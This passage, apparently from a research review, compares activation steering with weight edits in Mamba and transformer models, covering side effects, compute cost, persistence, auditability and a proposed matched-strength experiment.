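None of these studies establishes which approach does more damage at equal effect. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who varied the strength of all three kinds of change. In each case, the tendency towards the target rose roughly linearly and then levelled off, while their measure of competence was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides. The similar curves suggest no large difference in damage. However, the competence measure is the probability that the model writes one of two reference answers, so it also drops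 when the model gives a third answer that is just as good. It also doesn't test unrelated tasks.

### Trade-offs of the intervention and the architecture

Activation steering is easier to switch off and to vary between users than a weight change merged into the model. Keeping the weight change as a separate LoRA adapter removes much of this disadvantage. The difference comes from the kind of intervention, so it applies equally to Mamba and transformers.

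The computation needed to run the model also depends on the intervention. A merged weight change adds no work per token. Adding a vector to a residual stream of 2,560 numbers takes 2,560 additions, which is negligible in a model with billions of parameters. Some steering methods need far more computation. RE-Control, which Kunda and colleagues tested, takes 30 steps of gradient descent to compute a steering vector for the current input. In Mamba, editing the recurrent state adds overhead because the fast routines don't normally expose the state after each token.

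A weight change can be scaled if it is kept separate from the original weights, so adjustable strength is not unique to steering, though people often treat it as an advantage of that method. It matters more whether the model responds evenly as the strength changes, which depends partly on the architecture. In Mamba, the softplus function makes the response to `dt_proj.bias` uneven. Raising the bias by 2 increases a step size of 0.1 to 0.575, more than three times the increase from raising it by 1.

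Weight changes have an advantage when the effect should depend on the input. A rank-one fact edit can strongly affect text about Macron and barely affect text about the Eiffel Tower, whereas a fixed vector shifts both by the same amount unless other software controls when it is added. This difference comes from the intervention, but Mamba also has parameters that lack this selectivity. Edits to its decay parameters or step-size biases affect every text, as a fixed vector does.

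How long the effects of steering last after it stops depends mainly on the architecture. Suppose steering stops after 20 tokens. In a transformer, the affected keys and values from later layers stay in the attention cache, where every later token can still attend to them. In Mamba, the steered tokens' contribution to the state fades like that of any other tokens, though more slowly in some channels. In both architectures, the text generated during steering stays in the context and continues to influence the model.

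Removing the leftover effect early is simpler in a transformer than in Mamba. A transformer's cache has separate entries for each token, so software can discard the steered entries and everything after them, then process those tokens again. Mamba's state mixes all tokens, so software needs a copy of the state from before the steering began. A lasting weight change acts on every new token in either architecture, but a cache or state saved before the change was computed with the old weights.

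An auditor with the original checkpoint can find a weight change by subtracting the original weights from the current ones. If the difference in a matrix has rank one, it also gives the input direction that triggers the edit and the output direction that the edit adds. Steering leaves the checkpoint identical, so the auditor would have to inspect the software that runs the model. Predicting what a change does is harder than finding it. Steering has some advantage in prediction because of the forecasts from Ong and colleagues, while the studies of Mamba's decay rates offer no similar forecasts. These differences also come from the kind of intervention.

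Both approaches need access to the model's internals. Editing requires permission to change the weights or load an adapter. Steering requires software that can alter activations, and most methods also need to record activations to compute the steering vector. A customer who can only send text can do neither, whatever the architecture, and has to rely on prompting, which scored highest in AxBench.

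### Pythia, GPT-2 and Mamba under the same tests

Few studies apply the same intervention to both transformers and state-space models. Wang and Reid included Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, in their test of whether an edit can make a model name a chosen word. Sign-guarded steering succeeded on 298 of 399 trials in Pythia (75%), compared with 96% in Mamba-1 and 99% in Mamba-2. Coordinate exchange succeeded more often in Pythia (61%) than in Mamba-1 (19%) or Mamba-2 (34%). Testing only one of these rules would therefore give a misleading impression of which architecture is easier to steer.

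The edits weren't equally strong across models. Wang and Reid edited Pythia's residual stream at 17 layers, but edited both the residual stream and the recurrent state at 33 blocks of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 and at 13 blocks of Mamba-3. Sign-guarded edits to the residual stream alone succeeded on 713 of 728 trials in Mamba-3, so access to the state doesn't fully explain Mamba's higher scores. The rule also makes an edit larger when the activation contains more of the original word's direction, so the same formula can change activations much more in one model than in another. The trials differed too, because each model's predictions determined which target words were eligible.

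The difference between the architectures nearly disappeared on a harder test, in which the model had to answer a question about the edited concept. Coordinate exchange produced the requested answer on 5 of 90 questions in Pythia and on 6 or 7 in the Mamba models. All the models were already weak at this task, and Pythia answered only 19 of the original questions correctly.

Mohan and colleagues compared how strongly Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter transformer, respond to disturbances. Gradient sensitivity, their measure of how much a small change in the activations affects the output scores, averaged 75.7 in Mamba and 17.6 in GPT-2, a ratio of about 4.3. They also estimated the largest amplification of a disturbance between layers, which averaged 3,523 in Mamba and 251 in GPT-2. They report this as a 25.71-fold difference, but the ratio of the averages is about 14. Mamba's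 standard deviation was 6,964, roughly twice its average, so a few extreme values probably account for most of the gap.

These figures don't show that Mamba is more fragile. The same paper reports that Mamba's activations are much smaller than GPT-2's, so a disturbance of a given size is proportionally larger in Mamba. If two networks computed the same function but one had activations 4.3 times smaller, its gradient sensitivity would be 4.3 times higher. The models also differ in depth and training data. Mamba-130M has 24 layers to GPT-2's 12, and it was trained on the Pile, while the paper describes its GPT-2 as trained on WikiText-2, which also supplied the texts for much of the analysis. Even if Mamba is more sensitive, it would need smaller edits to reach the same effect, and the side effects might be no worse.

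### When each approach makes sense

The case for parameter edits is strongest when a change should be lasting and apply to every user, but only on certain inputs, such as questions about a shop's new closing time. A fixed steering vector can't limit the change to those inputs, and a weight change needs no extra software once merged. In Mamba, the best argument for parameter edits is that some have no steering equivalent, such as halving how fast every state entry fades, which no fixed vector in the residual stream can do.

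Steering makes the most sense when the change is temporary, differs between users or is still experimental. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained vector can often match a weight change at the same layer. Developers can also easily run the same request with and without the vector to look for side effects. If the vector works well and should apply to every token, they can store it as a permanent output bias. Steering is therefore a sensible first experiment even for someone who wants a lasting change in tone or style.

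### A fair experiment

Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8B suit a direct comparison because they are about the same size and were trained on the same data. At the same relative depth in each model, researchers could train a LoRA update to an output matrix and a steering vector added to that matrix's output, using the same examples and training objective for both.

The researchers would then adjust the strength of each change until it had the same effect on new prompts, such as raising the share of polite replies from 20% to 60%. Matching the effect is better than matching the size of the change, because activations have different scales in the two models. If a change can't reach 60% without garbling the text, it has failed, and the researchers should report that.

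The experiment would run all four versions, at the matched strength, on the same unrelated tests, including general questions, predictions on ordinary text and recall from early in a long document. It would compare each version with its unedited model and count the answers that broke and those that improved. It should cover many behaviours, since Ong and colleagues found four times as many side effects for one behaviour as for another. Random changes with the same average effect on the matrix's output would serve as a control.

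If LoRA broke fewer answers than the steering vector in both models, the reason would probably be the kind of intervention. If it did so only in Mamba, the reason might be the architecture or chance differences between the two training runs. Distinguishing between those two explanations would require several independently trained models of each architecture.

Edits to Mamba's decay rates need their own experiment because Pythia has no matching parameter. Researchers could compare these edits with repeated edits to Mamba's recurrent state. They could adjust both kinds of edit until each improved recall from a long document by the same amount, then test the model on short factual questions under each.
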